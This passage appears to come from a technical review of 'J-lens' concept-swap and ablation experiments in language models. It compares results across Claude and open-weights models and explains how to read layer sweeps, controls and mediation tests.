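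Nanda stresses that this kind of map shows where information is, not what the model computes with it. If a swap at one token stops working at some layer, the information may have moved to another token. Gurnee and colleagues usually swap at every position, which largely rules out this explanation, so a failure at a given layer is more likely to mean that the swap came too early or too late.

An early swap can also lose its effect because later layers restore the original concept. In an experiment with 90 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues left the J-lens directions unchanged and swapped only the rest of the intermediate concept's representation. The answer changed to the target on 28 percent of prompts. When they also held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their clean values, the rate fell to 6 percent, so most of the effect depended on later layers rebuilding the new concept along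 the J-lens directions. The same process could weaken an ordinary J-lens swap, which leaves the rest of "spider" in place for later layers to rebuild from.

### Why late swaps can fail

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon and then find his spouse, Yoko Ono. They found that models identify the intermediate person in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. Because the second lookup starts late, the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact it needs.

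A swap can create the same difficulty if it comes too late. Suppose a model stores facts about animals in its middle layers. If a researcher replaces spider with ant after those layers, the model may no longer be able to look up the number of legs, even though it would answer correctly if the prompt named an ant. The swap would then fail because of its timing, not because the model lacks the fact or doesn't use the direction.

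A swap may work in only a narrow range of layers. On the arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Gurnee and colleagues replaced each result in Claude Opus 4.5, one layer at a time, using differences between average activations. They measured the logit of the answer implied by the new number minus the logit of the correct answer, 49. Replacing 21 changed the model's answer only around L71. Replacing 42 worked around L79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

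Each number took effect at about the depth where it first reached the top of the J-lens list. This is good evidence, though from only one arithmetic expression, that the J-lens shows the steps when the model uses them. So a layer can work for one step and be useless for the next. Before L71, the averages for different values of the sum (here 21) may hardly differ because the model hasn't finished the addition, and after L71 the model has already used the sum.

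### Swapping the step or the answer

The vector for "ant" already contains some of the vector for "6", so a two-hop swap might insert the new answer directly. The layers at which the swap works also help address this concern.

Gurnee and colleagues ran two kinds of swap over different layer ranges. One exchanged the intermediate concepts, such as spider and ant, and the other exchanged the answers, such as "8" and "6". They compared how much each raised the log-probability of the expected output, using trials on Sonnet 4.5 in which the swap succeeded. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, or about four sampled layers.

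A simple case shows why this counts against the doubt. Suppose the vectors do contain the answers:

v(spider) = ρ·v(8) + r

v(ant) = ρ·v(6) + r′

Here, ρ is the amount of the answer in each vector, and r and r′ are the parts unrelated to either number. Suppose too that the vectors for "8" and "6" are perpendicular and equally long, and that the activation contains an amount s of spider, no ant and no other trace of the numbers. The intermediate swap changes the activation by

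s(v(ant) − v(spider)) = ρs(v(6) − v(8)) + s(r′ − r)

Because the spider vector contains some of "8", the answer swap would replace an amount ρs of "8" in the activation with the same amount of "6". This changes the activation by ρs(v(6) − v(8)), which is exactly the first part of the change above. So if the hidden answer caused the effect, both swaps would start working at the same depth. At layers where only the intermediate swap works, the effect must come from the other part, s(r′ − r).

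The result rules out a hidden answer as the full explanation at those earlier layers, but it doesn't rule out every kind of shortcut. The spider vector could carry information about leg count in a form that doesn't align with the vector for "8", and the answer swap wouldn't detect that. The 17 percent is also a median, so the gap may be much smaller on some prompts.

### Removing a concept early or late

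An ablation experiment shows more directly that the same word's J-lens vector can have different roles at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it. For example, a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower implies France. They asked the model to name either that country or a different one.

They kept 63 items on which the model did both reliably. It gave the implied concept a probability of at least 0.85 when asked to name it, and at most 0.15 when asked to avoid it. They then removed the concept's J-lens vector from either the early or the late part of the band:

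| Layers ablated | When asked to name the concept | When asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| L38–54 | Almost no change | Names it about five times as often |
| L75–92 | Less likely to name it | Even less likely to name it |

Each range contains five sampled layers, so the contrast isn't due to one ablation being wider. The items were selected for very low failure rates, which almost any disturbance could raise. As a control, Gurnee and colleagues applied an equally large change along the vector of another concept from the same category. This had a similar but much smaller effect on avoidance.

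In the early range, the model seems to use "France" to work out which answer to avoid. In the late range, the vector mainly pushes the model to output the word "France". A late swap can therefore succeed on a naming task just by making the model output the new word. On the legs question, the same late swap would favour "ant" instead of "6" and count as a failure. Gemma failed in this way when it answered "California" on the Dallas prompt.

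The early ablation also left naming almost intact, although it removed the concept's vector from five sampled layers. The model presumably recovered "France" afterwards from the rest of the activation or from other layers. A swap that covers only those early layers could lose its effect in the same way.

### One layer, a window or the whole band

A researcher can swap at one layer, across a window of a few neighbouring layers, or across the full band. Wider swaps usually have a stronger effect, but they make it harder to tell which layers produce it.

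A wide swap has a stronger effect partly because later layers have less opportunity to restore the original concept. A concept may also be present at some layers and absent from others. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far appeared near the top of the J-lens list somewhere in the band, but only one or two did at L79 alone, so a swap at L79 would have missed most of them.

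Their broader ablations show how much the width of a band matters. At each token, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, excluding directions for words the model was likely to output next. The light, medium and heavy versions differed only in the range of layers. On two-hop prompts, accuracy fell from near the maximum to almost zero under the heavy version. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less, so the drop wasn't due to general damage to the model. But when the researchers asked for open-ended descriptions of experience, ablating later layer ranges tended to make the responses incoherent. A wide band can therefore cause side effects as well as strengthen the intervention. With some ways of repeating the swap, widening the band also multiplies or cancels the edit.

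The trade-off between strength and precision goes back to causal tracing, in which Meng and colleagues damaged a prompt with noise and restored parts of the clean run. Restoring a whole residual stream vector at one layer was enough, because the vector contains everything that earlier layers have added. An MLP's output contains only what one layer adds, so they restored the outputs of several neighbouring layers at once. A J-lens swap is somewhere in between, because it edits the accumulated residual stream but only along two directions.

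Swapping a window of layers makes the location of an effect less precise. If only layer 20 matters, any five-layer window centred between layers 18 and 22 will include it, so the results show an effect five layers wide. The layers in a window can also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, as Zhang and Nanda found for MLPs. A strong result for layers 18 to 22 therefore measures their combined effect, and dividing it equally among the five layers would be wrong.

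Changing one edge of the band at a time is more informative. A researcher can keep the upper edge at L92 and start the swap later and later. If success stays level until the start passes L60 and then collapses, the layers before L60 weren't necessary, although they might have been sufficient on their own. Keeping the lower edge fixed and ending the swap earlier and earlier shows which of the later layers are unnecessary.

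*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines the common practice of finding where a model represents a fact and then editing there to confirm the location. It argues that a successful edit doesn't establish that the location was necessary, that it was the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the localisation effect is stronger. It also shows better editing results at places other than those localisation identified.

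Those results concern lasting edits to a model's weights, but the same argument applies to swaps, which change activations for a single run. If swaps succeed most often at L60, L60 is a good place to redirect the model, but the model may have inferred "spider" well before that layer and may look up the number of legs well after it.

### How to read a layer sweep

A layer sweep repeats the same swap at a series of depths and plots the results. The prompts, swap strength, token positions and window width should stay the same at every depth. The researcher should include only prompts that the model answers correctly for both the source and the target concept, since otherwise a low success rate could reflect facts the model doesn't know.

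Two useful curves are the swap success rate and the median rank of the target answer, with rank on a logarithmic axis. Adding the rank of the target concept's own name, such as "ant", helps to identify late swaps that merely write the word. These invented results show how the curves can differ:

| Centre of the window | Swap success rate | Median rank of the target answer | Median rank of the target concept's name |
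|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0% | 40 | 900 |
| 20% | 0% | 38 | 850 |
| 40% | 30% | 3 | 150 |
| 55% | 60% | 1 | 60 |
| 75% | 35% | 25 | 8 |
| 95% | 0% | 45 | 1 |

The success rates at 40 and 75 percent depth are similar, but the median ranks are very different. At 40 percent, the median target answer ranks third, so many of the failures are near misses. A wider window or a stronger swap might turn them into successes. At 75 percent, the swap works on about a third of the prompts and barely helps on at least half. This may be because the model finishes the lookup at different depths on different prompts, so the swap comes in time for some and too late for others. Plotting each prompt separately would test this.

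If more than half of the trials succeed, the median rank must be 1. In the example, the median at 55 percent depth would stay at 1 even if the success rate rose from 60 to 100 percent. A higher percentile, such as the rank that 90 percent of the trials reach or beat, is therefore more informative when the success rate is above 50 percent. Below 50 percent, the median describes a failed trial, so it can improve while the success rate stays at zero.

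The last column shows that the swap at 95 percent depth had a large effect, making the model output "ant". Both curves make this swap look useless, so without that column, a reader could mistake the result for the failure at 20 percent depth, where the swap hardly changed the output.

The size of the edit also varies with depth, because the swap formula makes a small change when the source concept is weak. If success rises with depth, the model may have begun to use the concept, or the edits may only have become larger. Plotting the length of each edit relative to the activation would help to separate these explanations, as would testing a random edit of the same length at each depth. A researcher who then picks the band with the best results would need to measure its success rate on new prompts.

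## Do swaps work on open-weights models?

J-lens swaps work on open-weights models, but their success rates vary as widely as on Claude. In the experiment with 192 trials, swaps succeed about as often on Qwen3.6-27B as on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On two-hop prompts, the rates range from 98 percent on one model to 6 percent on another, partly because researchers set up their tests differently. In several smaller models, the swaps also change answers they shouldn't.

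### Two replications on Qwen3.6-27B

A group outside Anthropic used an advance draft of the paper to repeat several of its experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. They measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer, so their results aren't success rates. Swaps had a weak positive effect when the model named an item it had picked, and swaps of a concept in a multilingual task also worked. Swaps of planned rhymes and arithmetic steps failed. The group thought their own mistakes or the model's weaker abilities could explain those failures.

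On two-hop prompts, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer itself worked better throughout. On Claude, the intermediate swap takes effect at earlier layers than the answer swap, which is the main evidence that it doesn't just insert the new answer. The group didn't find this earlier effect on Qwen. They suspected that their prompts were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related.

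*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* covers the same model in a larger study and counts successes. It also includes two unusual models that run the same layers several times. The Claude column contains the paper's figures for the original study:

| Task | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Two-hop prompts | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
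| One swap, many questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

For Qwen, all three rates are close to Claude's. The 42 percent is about 81 successes in 192 trials, compared with 76 on Claude, and the margin of error on each rate is about 7 percentage points. But the same swaps may not have succeeded on both models. On Claude, more than half of the successes came from countries and none from number words, and a different mix on Qwen could produce a similar total.

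The two replications are compatible, because intermediate swaps can succeed on half of the prompts even if answer swaps would do better. The 52 percent success rate alone doesn't show whether Qwen looks up a fact about the new concept or whether the new vector already contains the answer.

### What models with repeated layers add

Ouro-2.6B passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, has two opening layers, a core of four layers that the researchers ran 16 times, and two closing layers. Counting every repetition, Ouro has 192 layers and Huginn has 68.

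The researchers found that on Ouro, a swap has to cover every remaining pass, because each pass tends to rebuild the original concept. This happens because Ouro's developers trained it to make a usable prediction at the end of every pass. Each pass therefore turns its conclusions into something close to output words, and the next pass works out the intermediate concepts again.

Huginn feeds its encoding of the prompt back into the core at every repetition. When the researchers swapped in another prompt's encoding partway through, the old answer faded within about two repetitions. J-lens edits on Huginn also work only over about two repetitions, and editing only the last such window works as well as editing all of them. So the best layer band depends on how a model maintains a concept, and a band that works on one architecture may not work on another.

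Huginn's results also show that the naming task reveals little about reasoning. A swap changed the item that Huginn named in 98 percent of trials, the best rate of any model in the table, but only 5 of 90 two-hop swaps succeeded. One likely reason is that Huginn often doesn't work out the intermediate concept, so the swap has nothing to redirect. When asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Huginn answered the euro, and "Italy" barely appeared in its J-lens readings at any depth. Ouro answered "the Italian lira", and its readings of "Italy" grew stronger from pass to pass.

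Missing facts also explain some of the two-hop failures. The paper lists base rates of 63 percent for Qwen, 48 percent for Ouro and 28 percent for Huginn, presumably the shares of prompts that each model answers correctly without a swap. A swap can succeed only if the model can produce the relevant fact about the target concept, so the base rate is a rough ceiling on swap success. Qwen's swap success rate is about 83 percent of its base rate, Ouro's about 60 percent and Huginn's about 20 percent. The models still rank in the same order, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation.

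### Which words swap on Gemma

Zahedi and colleagues edited a single vector at one layer of Gemma-3-4B-it, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. Across four one-step tasks, their success rate was 73 percent on countries and capitals, 45 percent on which company makes a product, 1 percent on translations from English to French, and zero on antonyms.

In those two tasks, copying the whole vector from a prompt containing the new word made Gemma give the right antonym in 80 percent of cases and the right translation in 88 percent. The copied vector therefore contained the new word, but the J-lens directions didn't capture it.

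The readings support this explanation. The J-lens ranks a country first or second in the vocabulary at that country's own token from layer 1 onwards. At layer 4, it ranks the antonym and translation words only about 200th at their own tokens. Words with more senses in WordNet, a lexical database, ranked worse. For example, "flat" has 24 senses, while "decorative" has one. Zahedi and colleagues think averaging is responsible. A J-lens vector keeps the effects a word has consistently across contexts, and a word with many senses has few such effects until the context settles which sense applies, at around layer 16.

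By then, few layers remain in which a swap can work. In an antonym prompt, replacing "undue" with "rural" changed the answer from "due" to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. From layer 21, information about the word had already passed to later tokens. "Comfortable" first entered the J-lens top five at layer 23, so a swap towards "unfold" never worked. The "undue" swap was the only success among 100 antonym pairs, and it needed twice the strength used in the main test.

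This could also be part of the reason that number words, which appear in many kinds of text, never swapped on Claude.

Gemma's two-hop results were much better. Swapping the state at the city's token worked for 92 percent of the American pairs, and swapping the country there worked for 98 percent of the pairs from elsewhere. Swaps using directions from the unembedding worked for only 38 and 25 percent, respectively. Replacing the city, for example Dallas with Oakland, worked for 65 and 85 percent. Changing the state, which the prompt doesn't mention, worked better than changing the city, which it does, and this suggests that later tokens mainly read the state.

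For cities outside America, though, the J-lens at the last token showed the capital no later than the country in 77 percent of items. A memorised link from city to capital would produce this pattern, but swapping the country still changed nearly every answer. Gemma may retrieve the capital at the city's token, before the information reaches the end of the prompt. An answer swap at the city's token would help test this.

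### Concepts with longer names

Gong and colleagues found that swaps also work on five open-weights models when a concept's name spans several tokens. Their full swap brought the target answer into the top ten in 27.6 to 60.9 percent of trials. In 15.7 to 59.4 percent of trials, the original answer also left the top ten. Random directions of matching size had both effects in at most 1.6 percent of trials.

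With the template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built for longer names, the stricter rate was only 1.4 to 9.8 percent. On Claude, template swaps had worked about as well as J-lens swaps. The difference could come from the models, but the template lens also depends heavily on the passages researchers write for each word and on how they scale the directions. These results therefore don't establish that templates work only on Claude.

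### France, China and the Germany control

*JLence*, a small replication that has not been peer reviewed, swapped France for China across a band of middle layers and asked about the capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed. The results are probabilities on a handful of prompts, so 0.90 means the model gave one answer a probability of 90 percent, not that 90 percent of swaps succeeded.

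On Qwen2.5-1.5B, "Europe" had a probability of 0.70 before the swap, and "Asia" had 0.70 afterwards. On Qwen2.5-7B, "Europe" had 0.88 before and "Asia" had 0.90 afterwards. Gemma-2-9b-it gave the strongest results. "Asia" reached 0.96 after the swap, and in other swaps the answer changed from "Paris" (0.45) to "Beijing" (0.42) and from "French" (0.63) to "Mandarin" (0.64).

The author then applied the France–China swap to a prompt about Germany, where the answer should stay "Berlin". Qwen2.5-7B still answered "Berlin" and gave "Beijing" a probability of about 0.005. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008. On Gemma-2-9b-it, the top answer changed from "Berlin" (0.58) to "Beijing" (0.72), a higher probability than "Beijing" reached on the France prompt (0.42). The swap on Gemma therefore acted on European countries more generally, not just on France.

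The author's explanation for the smallest model is that the directions for European countries overlap, and the swap formula shows how this could spoil the control. Suppose that the vectors for France and China are perpendicular and that all the country vectors have length 1. Let the activation on the Germany prompt be an amount s of the Germany vector, v_G. The swap then changes it by

αs(ρ − κ)(v_China − v_France)

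where ρ is the cosine similarity of Germany to France and κ is its similarity to China. On a France prompt with the same amount of France, the change would be αs(v_China − v_France). The edit on the Germany prompt is therefore ρ − κ times as long. If Germany's similarity is 0.6 to France and 0.2 to China, the unwanted edit is 40 percent as long as the intended one. At double strength, it is 80 percent as long as a normal swap on the France prompt.

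A control can fail because the vectors overlap, because the swap is too strong, or both. Trying several strengths would help separate these causes. If some strength changes the France answers and leaves "Berlin" in place, the vectors are specific enough for a clean swap, and a failure at higher strength is only weak evidence about how the model represents countries. If no strength does both, the overlap prevents a clean swap with those vectors.

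Another result from Claude did not replicate on the open-weights models. When the author swapped Spanish for French, all three models changed their answer about the language of the text, but they also continued the text in French, whereas Claude continued in Spanish. On Gemma, the share of continuations in the right language fell from 100 to 24 percent. The author attributes the difference to scale, since Claude models are presumably far larger, and to Gurnee and colleagues' more elaborate method of breaking activations down into J-lens directions. But the language experiment on Claude was itself a swap, so the elaborate method can't account for much of this result. Another possible explanation is that the edit was too strong.

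Ablation on Gemma-2-9b-it showed no selective effect on reasoning either. Removing 40 main J-lens directions across layers 15 to 32 reduced multi-step reasoning performance by 35.6 percent, while removing random directions reduced it by 31.8 percent.

### Small models are easy to push too far

Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring the internals of language models, lets users run J-lens swaps in a browser. When its team added more models, they noticed that swaps on the smaller ones were easy to overdo and that users had to select fewer layers to get the intended answer. They noticed this through use and gave no success rates, but it fits the side effects in *JLence*.

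Part of the reason may be that a window of ten layers covers 16 percent of a 64-layer model but 38 percent of a 26-layer one such as Gemma-3-1B. If the edits accumulate from layer to layer, the smaller model also has fewer unedited layers to dilute their effect. Anyone moving an experiment from a large model to a small one should therefore scale the band by depth and then try lower strengths, instead of copying the original settings.

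A swap that is too strong can produce "Beijing" for many wrong prompts as well as the right one, and checking only the intended answer would miss this. In the France experiment, Gemma-2-9b-it looked like the most successful of the three models until the Germany prompt.

### Tests that only read the model

Not every replication of the J-lens tested a swap. *J-Space* reports spider readings from Gemma 3 4B but no swap on that model, and the spider-to-ant swap it describes was on Claude. The Gemma readings and the results of Zahedi and colleagues on the chat version of the same model make it likely that a spider swap would work on Gemma, but they don't establish it.

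The same goes for a negative result on GPT-2, where the logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the J-lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The test involved no swaps, and on Claude the J-lens makes better swaps than the logit lens even though it is the worse predictor there too.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* illustrates why a swap can work even when the readout rarely matches the model's output. Between a middle layer of Qwen3.6-27B and one 39 layers later, the average Jacobian loses most of the activation, and the resulting readout matches the model's top output only 2 percent of the time. But "Italy" still appears in the readout for the boot riddle. A swap needs only two directions, and a few can survive the averaging when nearly everything else cancels out.

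### The results side by side

This table brings together the main swap results. The last column gives the closest available comparison, which differs from study to study.

| Model and task | Source | Edit | Trials | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, one swap, many questions | *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* | Layers 24–48 of 64 | 192 | Target first in 42% | 40% on Claude |
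| Gemma-3-4B-it, capitals of countries | Zahedi and colleagues | One token, layer 20 of 34, strength 2 | 100 pairs | Target first in 73% | Random edit: 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, antonyms | Zahedi and colleagues | One token, each layer in turn, strength 2 | 100 pairs | Target first in 0% | Whole-vector copy: 80% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, American two-hop prompts | Zahedi and colleagues | City token, layer 21 of 34, strength 4 | 40 pairs | Target first in 92% | Random edit: 0% |
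| Five models, longer concepts | Gong and colleagues | Remove source, add target | 2,400 on Llama-3.1-8B | Target in top ten, original out, in 15.7–59.4% | Random direction: 0.8–1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, France to China | *JLence* | Layers 9–19 of about 28 | A few prompts | "Asia" at 0.70 | Germany answer changes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, France to China | *JLence* | Layers 9–19 of about 28 | A few prompts | "Asia" at 0.90 | Germany answer holds |
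| Gemma-2-9b-it, France to China | *JLence* | Layers 14–29 of 42 | A few prompts | "Asia" at 0.96 | Germany answer changes |

Zahedi and colleagues' strength, s, multiplies only what a swap adds, so it isn't on the same scale as α. If the source is present in an amount a, the target is absent, and the two vectors are perpendicular with length 1, the lengths of the edits are

a√(1 + s²) for Zahedi and colleagues

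αa√2 for the exchange

At s = 4, the edit adds four times as much of the target as there was of the source. Its size is 4.12a, almost three times the 1.41a of a plain exchange. The 92 percent on two-hop prompts therefore comes from a strong edit at one token and one layer. Gurnee and colleagues make weaker edits at many tokens and layers, so it isn't obvious which intervention is stronger overall.

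### Why the results disagree

Evidence is mixed on whether model size, the most obvious explanation, accounts for the differences between Claude and small open models. In a pilot on Gemma-3-1B, the J-lens swap succeeded on 90 percent of country questions, compared with 73 percent on the 4B model, though the filter for correct answers may have left the smaller model with easier countries. Huginn has more parameters than Ouro but did much worse on two-hop prompts. The Germany control failed on the smallest and largest of the three models but held on the middle one, and these models come from two different families. A fair test of size would use several models from one family and only facts that all of them know.

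Prompts that a model can't answer probably account for much of the variation in success rates. Zahedi and colleagues left out nearly half of their American questions because Gemma couldn't answer them correctly. Most of its errors were intermediate answers, such as "Florida" when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa. Including those questions could have made the success rate far lower, even with the same model and edit.

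The layer band also differs between studies. On Qwen3.6-27B, layers 24 to 48 run from about 38 to 75 percent of the model's depth, and the *JLence* bands cover roughly 32 to 69 percent. Claude's band continues to 92 percent. The group that first tested Qwen3.6-27B found two or three overlapping groups of middle layers, where Claude has one fairly clean band. Claude's percentages are therefore only a starting point for other models. If swaps at those layers have a low success rate, researchers should run a layer sweep before drawing conclusions about the model.

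Differences in the vectors may matter too. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* scales each J-lens vector to length 1, which Gurnee and colleagues do not, so the same α can produce a different edit. The rule for repeating a swap across layers could have a larger effect. The Gemma band in *JLence* has 16 layers, an even number, so the swaps would have cancelled out if the code exchanged the current coordinates at normal strength and the layers added nothing in between. They didn't cancel out, but we can't tell from the result whether the model's layers or the code prevented it.

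### Public lenses and tools

Lens fitting is probably a smaller source of disagreement, since Gurnee and colleagues got good readings from as few as 10 prompts. It is also the part of an experiment that researchers no longer need to repeat for many models. Neuronpedia offers lenses for 36 models, the largest of them Llama 70B, and according to *J-Space*, its lens for Gemma 3 4B used 616 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Other collections add more models:

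- *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Gemma-3-27b-it and the roughly 280-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each lens uses 25 prompts. The collection also has a variant, the R-lens, that gives cleaner readings in early layers.
- *jspace lenses* covers five models, including two from the Gemma 4 family with lenses from 100 prompts, and comes with the raw results of its evaluations.
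- *jspace-lenses*, a separate project despite the name, covers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 prompts each.

The last of these estimates the Jacobian with random directions instead of computing it row by row. If z is a vector of random +1s and −1s, the average of z(zᵀJ) is J, because the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix. Each backward pass gives zᵀJ for one z, so using 32 random directions takes 32 passes instead of 4,096 on Llama-3.1-8B.

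The estimator adds noise to the J-lens vectors. If it draws 32 new directions for each of the 1,000 prompts, and the Jacobian is about the same in every prompt, the noise in a typical vector is about √(4,096/32,000), or 36 percent, of the vector's length. The estimated vector would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.94 to the exact one. Real Jacobians vary between prompts, which makes the noise larger. The noise may hardly affect a list of top words, but a swap would also add it to the activation, and a stronger swap would add more of it.

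A researcher can try a first swap in a browser with Neuronpedia or *Jacobian Lens Playground*. The playground can also add a single direction without removing another, and its released lenses use 1,000 prompts. Measuring a success rate requires a script, because it involves running hundreds of prompts with fixed settings. Researchers can use Anthropic's released prompts to run the same questions on several open-weights models and change only the lens, the band or the strength.

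## What does a successful or failed swap show about the model?

If swapping spider for ant changes the answer from "8" to "6", then changing that component of the activation is sufficient to redirect the answer on that prompt. The rest of the network can respond to the new component much as it would if the prompt were about an ant. The swap doesn't show that the component is necessary for the answer, that no other component would have the same effect, or that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes.

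### Sufficient without being necessary

Suppose a model represents the animal in two parts of its activation, one along the J-lens vectors and the other in the remainder. The J-lens part adds 2 to a score when it represents a spider and subtracts 2 when it represents an ant. The remainder adds or subtracts 1 in the same way. The model answers "8" if the score is positive and "6" if it is negative.

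| Edit | J-lens part | Remainder | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +1 | 3 | "8" |
| Swap the J-lens part | −2 | +1 | −1 | "6" |
| Remove the J-lens part | 0 | +1 | 1 | "8" |
| Swap the remainder | +2 | −1 | 1 | "8" |
| Remove the J-lens part and swap the remainder | 0 | −1 | −1 | "6" |

Swapping the J-lens part successfully changes the model's answer, but the model still answers "8" when that part is removed. The part is therefore enough to redirect the answer, even though the model doesn't need it to produce "8". The swap alone would not show that the remainder matters.

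Ablation is the natural test of necessity. The broad ablation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which brought two-hop accuracy close to zero, had very uneven effects across fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest version left Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost as good as before at multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Its performance on translation, summarising, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of an unedited Claude Haiku 4.5. On maths problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced what it would otherwise have held internally.

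Two-hop answers probably depend on something in the J-lens part of the activation. But the ablation removes ten directions at a time, so it doesn't show that answering the legs question requires "spider" in particular.

An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. In an outside review of the study, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, expects errors in the J-lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). If a vector only roughly matches the model's own direction for a concept, removing it takes out only part of the concept. Subtracting more than is there can compensate, but it also pushes the activation further in the direction of the vector's error.

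Nanda's group found that when Qwen3.6-27B read an ambiguous sentence, Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the J-lens. Steering away from those tokens made the model less likely to notice, for example, that "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" is a pun. In one reply, it praised the egg's nutritional value instead. Plain ablation of the same tokens had little effect. The model may not need them, or the ablation may have left most of the concept in place. The group counted only coherent, on-topic replies, but Nanda still doesn't rule out that the steering worked by damaging the model.

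### The right answer by a different route

A successful swap doesn't establish how the model reached the new answer either. Nanda considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Suppose that there is a general direction f for things French and another, g, for things Chinese, and that

v(France) ≈ f + country

v(Paris) ≈ f + capital

v(China) ≈ g + country

If f and g are the vectors for France and China, swapping France for China adds g − f to the activation. If the model had already combined f with a vector for "capital" to represent Paris, the edit changes f + capital to g + capital, which represents Beijing. The swap succeeds even though the model never identified a country and then looked up its capital.

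Nanda thinks this is unlikely on Claude, where intermediate swaps take effect earlier than answer swaps. He suspects it happened on some of his group's Qwen prompts, where swapping the answer worked better. The explanation also doesn't fit every task. In one experiment, Claude either repeats or switches its last choice between A and B, and Nanda found no good alternative account of it. "Switch" means B only if the last choice was A, so a fixed vector for "switch" can't have the answer built in.

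### Are J-lens directions special?

Some other direction that encodes "spider" might redirect the answer just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the intermediate concepts without the J-lens. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, they collected other prompts that hint at the same concept in different ways and ask different questions about it. They averaged the activations on these prompts and subtracted the average over all concepts. They call the result a probe, though it is not a trained classifier.

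They then split each probe into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component approximates the probe with a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, all with nonnegative weights. It typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance.

They did the same for the task in which Claude names an item it has picked. They computed the concept vectors by taking activations on prompts such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space component used 16 J-lens vectors and accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

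| What the swap exchanges | Two-hop prompts, target answer first | Naming an item, target in top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% | 88% |
| J-space components | 61% | 59% |
| Remainders | 28% | 5% |
| Remainders, with J-lens coordinates held at clean values | 6% | 0% |

The two-hop column is the better evidence because the model has to output a word other than the one swapped in. A small part of the probe still redirected the answer more than twice as often as the large remainder did.

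Whether an activation is "outside the J-space" depends on how many J-lens vectors the mixture may include. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so with enough vectors a researcher could typically build any activation. The boundary exists only because Gurnee and colleagues limit the mixture to 16 or 25 vectors.

### What matching the size of the edits controls for

In the naming experiment, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every edit to the same length. This rules out the possibility that the J-space component did better only because its edit was larger, but it also favours that component. If the J-space component holds 6.5 percent of a vector's variance, its length is √0.065, or about 0.25 of the whole, while the remainder's is √0.935, or about 0.97. Making the two lengths equal enlarges the J-space component almost fourfold relative to the remainder.

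The matched comparison therefore measures effect per unit of length, not how much each part contributes when the model picks soccer in an ordinary run. A component three times as effective per unit as the remainder, but a quarter as long, would contribute less.

Gurnee and colleagues describe no rescaling for the two-hop swaps. If those edits kept their natural proportions, the remainder's edit was about 2.6 times as long as the other edit and still succeeded less than half as often. That would make the two-hop result more impressive than the same result from edits of equal length.

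Later layers can respond differently to vectors of the same length. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP amplifies different directions. In the middle band, its output for J-lens vectors was up to about ten times as large as for random directions, while it amplified the output directions of individual neurons no more than random ones. Later layers therefore appear to respond more to J-lens directions, which is a reason to think these directions are special. But this also makes a random direction of the same length an easy control to beat. The J-lens vector of an unrelated concept is a harder control, because later layers should respond to it too.

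J-lens vectors probably only approximate the directions the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues also tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break activations into many candidate concepts. In the early part of the band, the next MLP amplified the features most aligned with the J-lens even more than it amplified the J-lens vectors. They take this as a sign that the lens only partly captures the underlying directions.

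### Clamping as a mediation test

Swapping the remainders succeeded on about 25 of the 90 two-hop prompts. Clamping the original concept's J-lens coordinates, along with those of related words in its J-space component, reduced this to about 5. The clamp is meant to stop later layers from using the remainder to rebuild the new concept along the J-lens directions.

By the logic of mediation analysis, if blocking a path removes most of an effect, most of the effect went through that path. Here, blocking the path removed about four fifths of the successes.

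But besides blocking a path, the clamp keeps "spider" at full strength, which continues to favour "8". In the invented model, swapping the remainder while the J-lens part stays at +2 gives a score of 1, so the swap fails every time even though the remainder supplies a third of the original score. A fairer test would set the J-lens coordinates to a neutral value, such as their average over many prompts, and then swap the remainder. If the target answer still rarely appeared, the remainder would have little influence of its own. Measuring logit differences would also help, because they would show a contribution too small to change the top answer.

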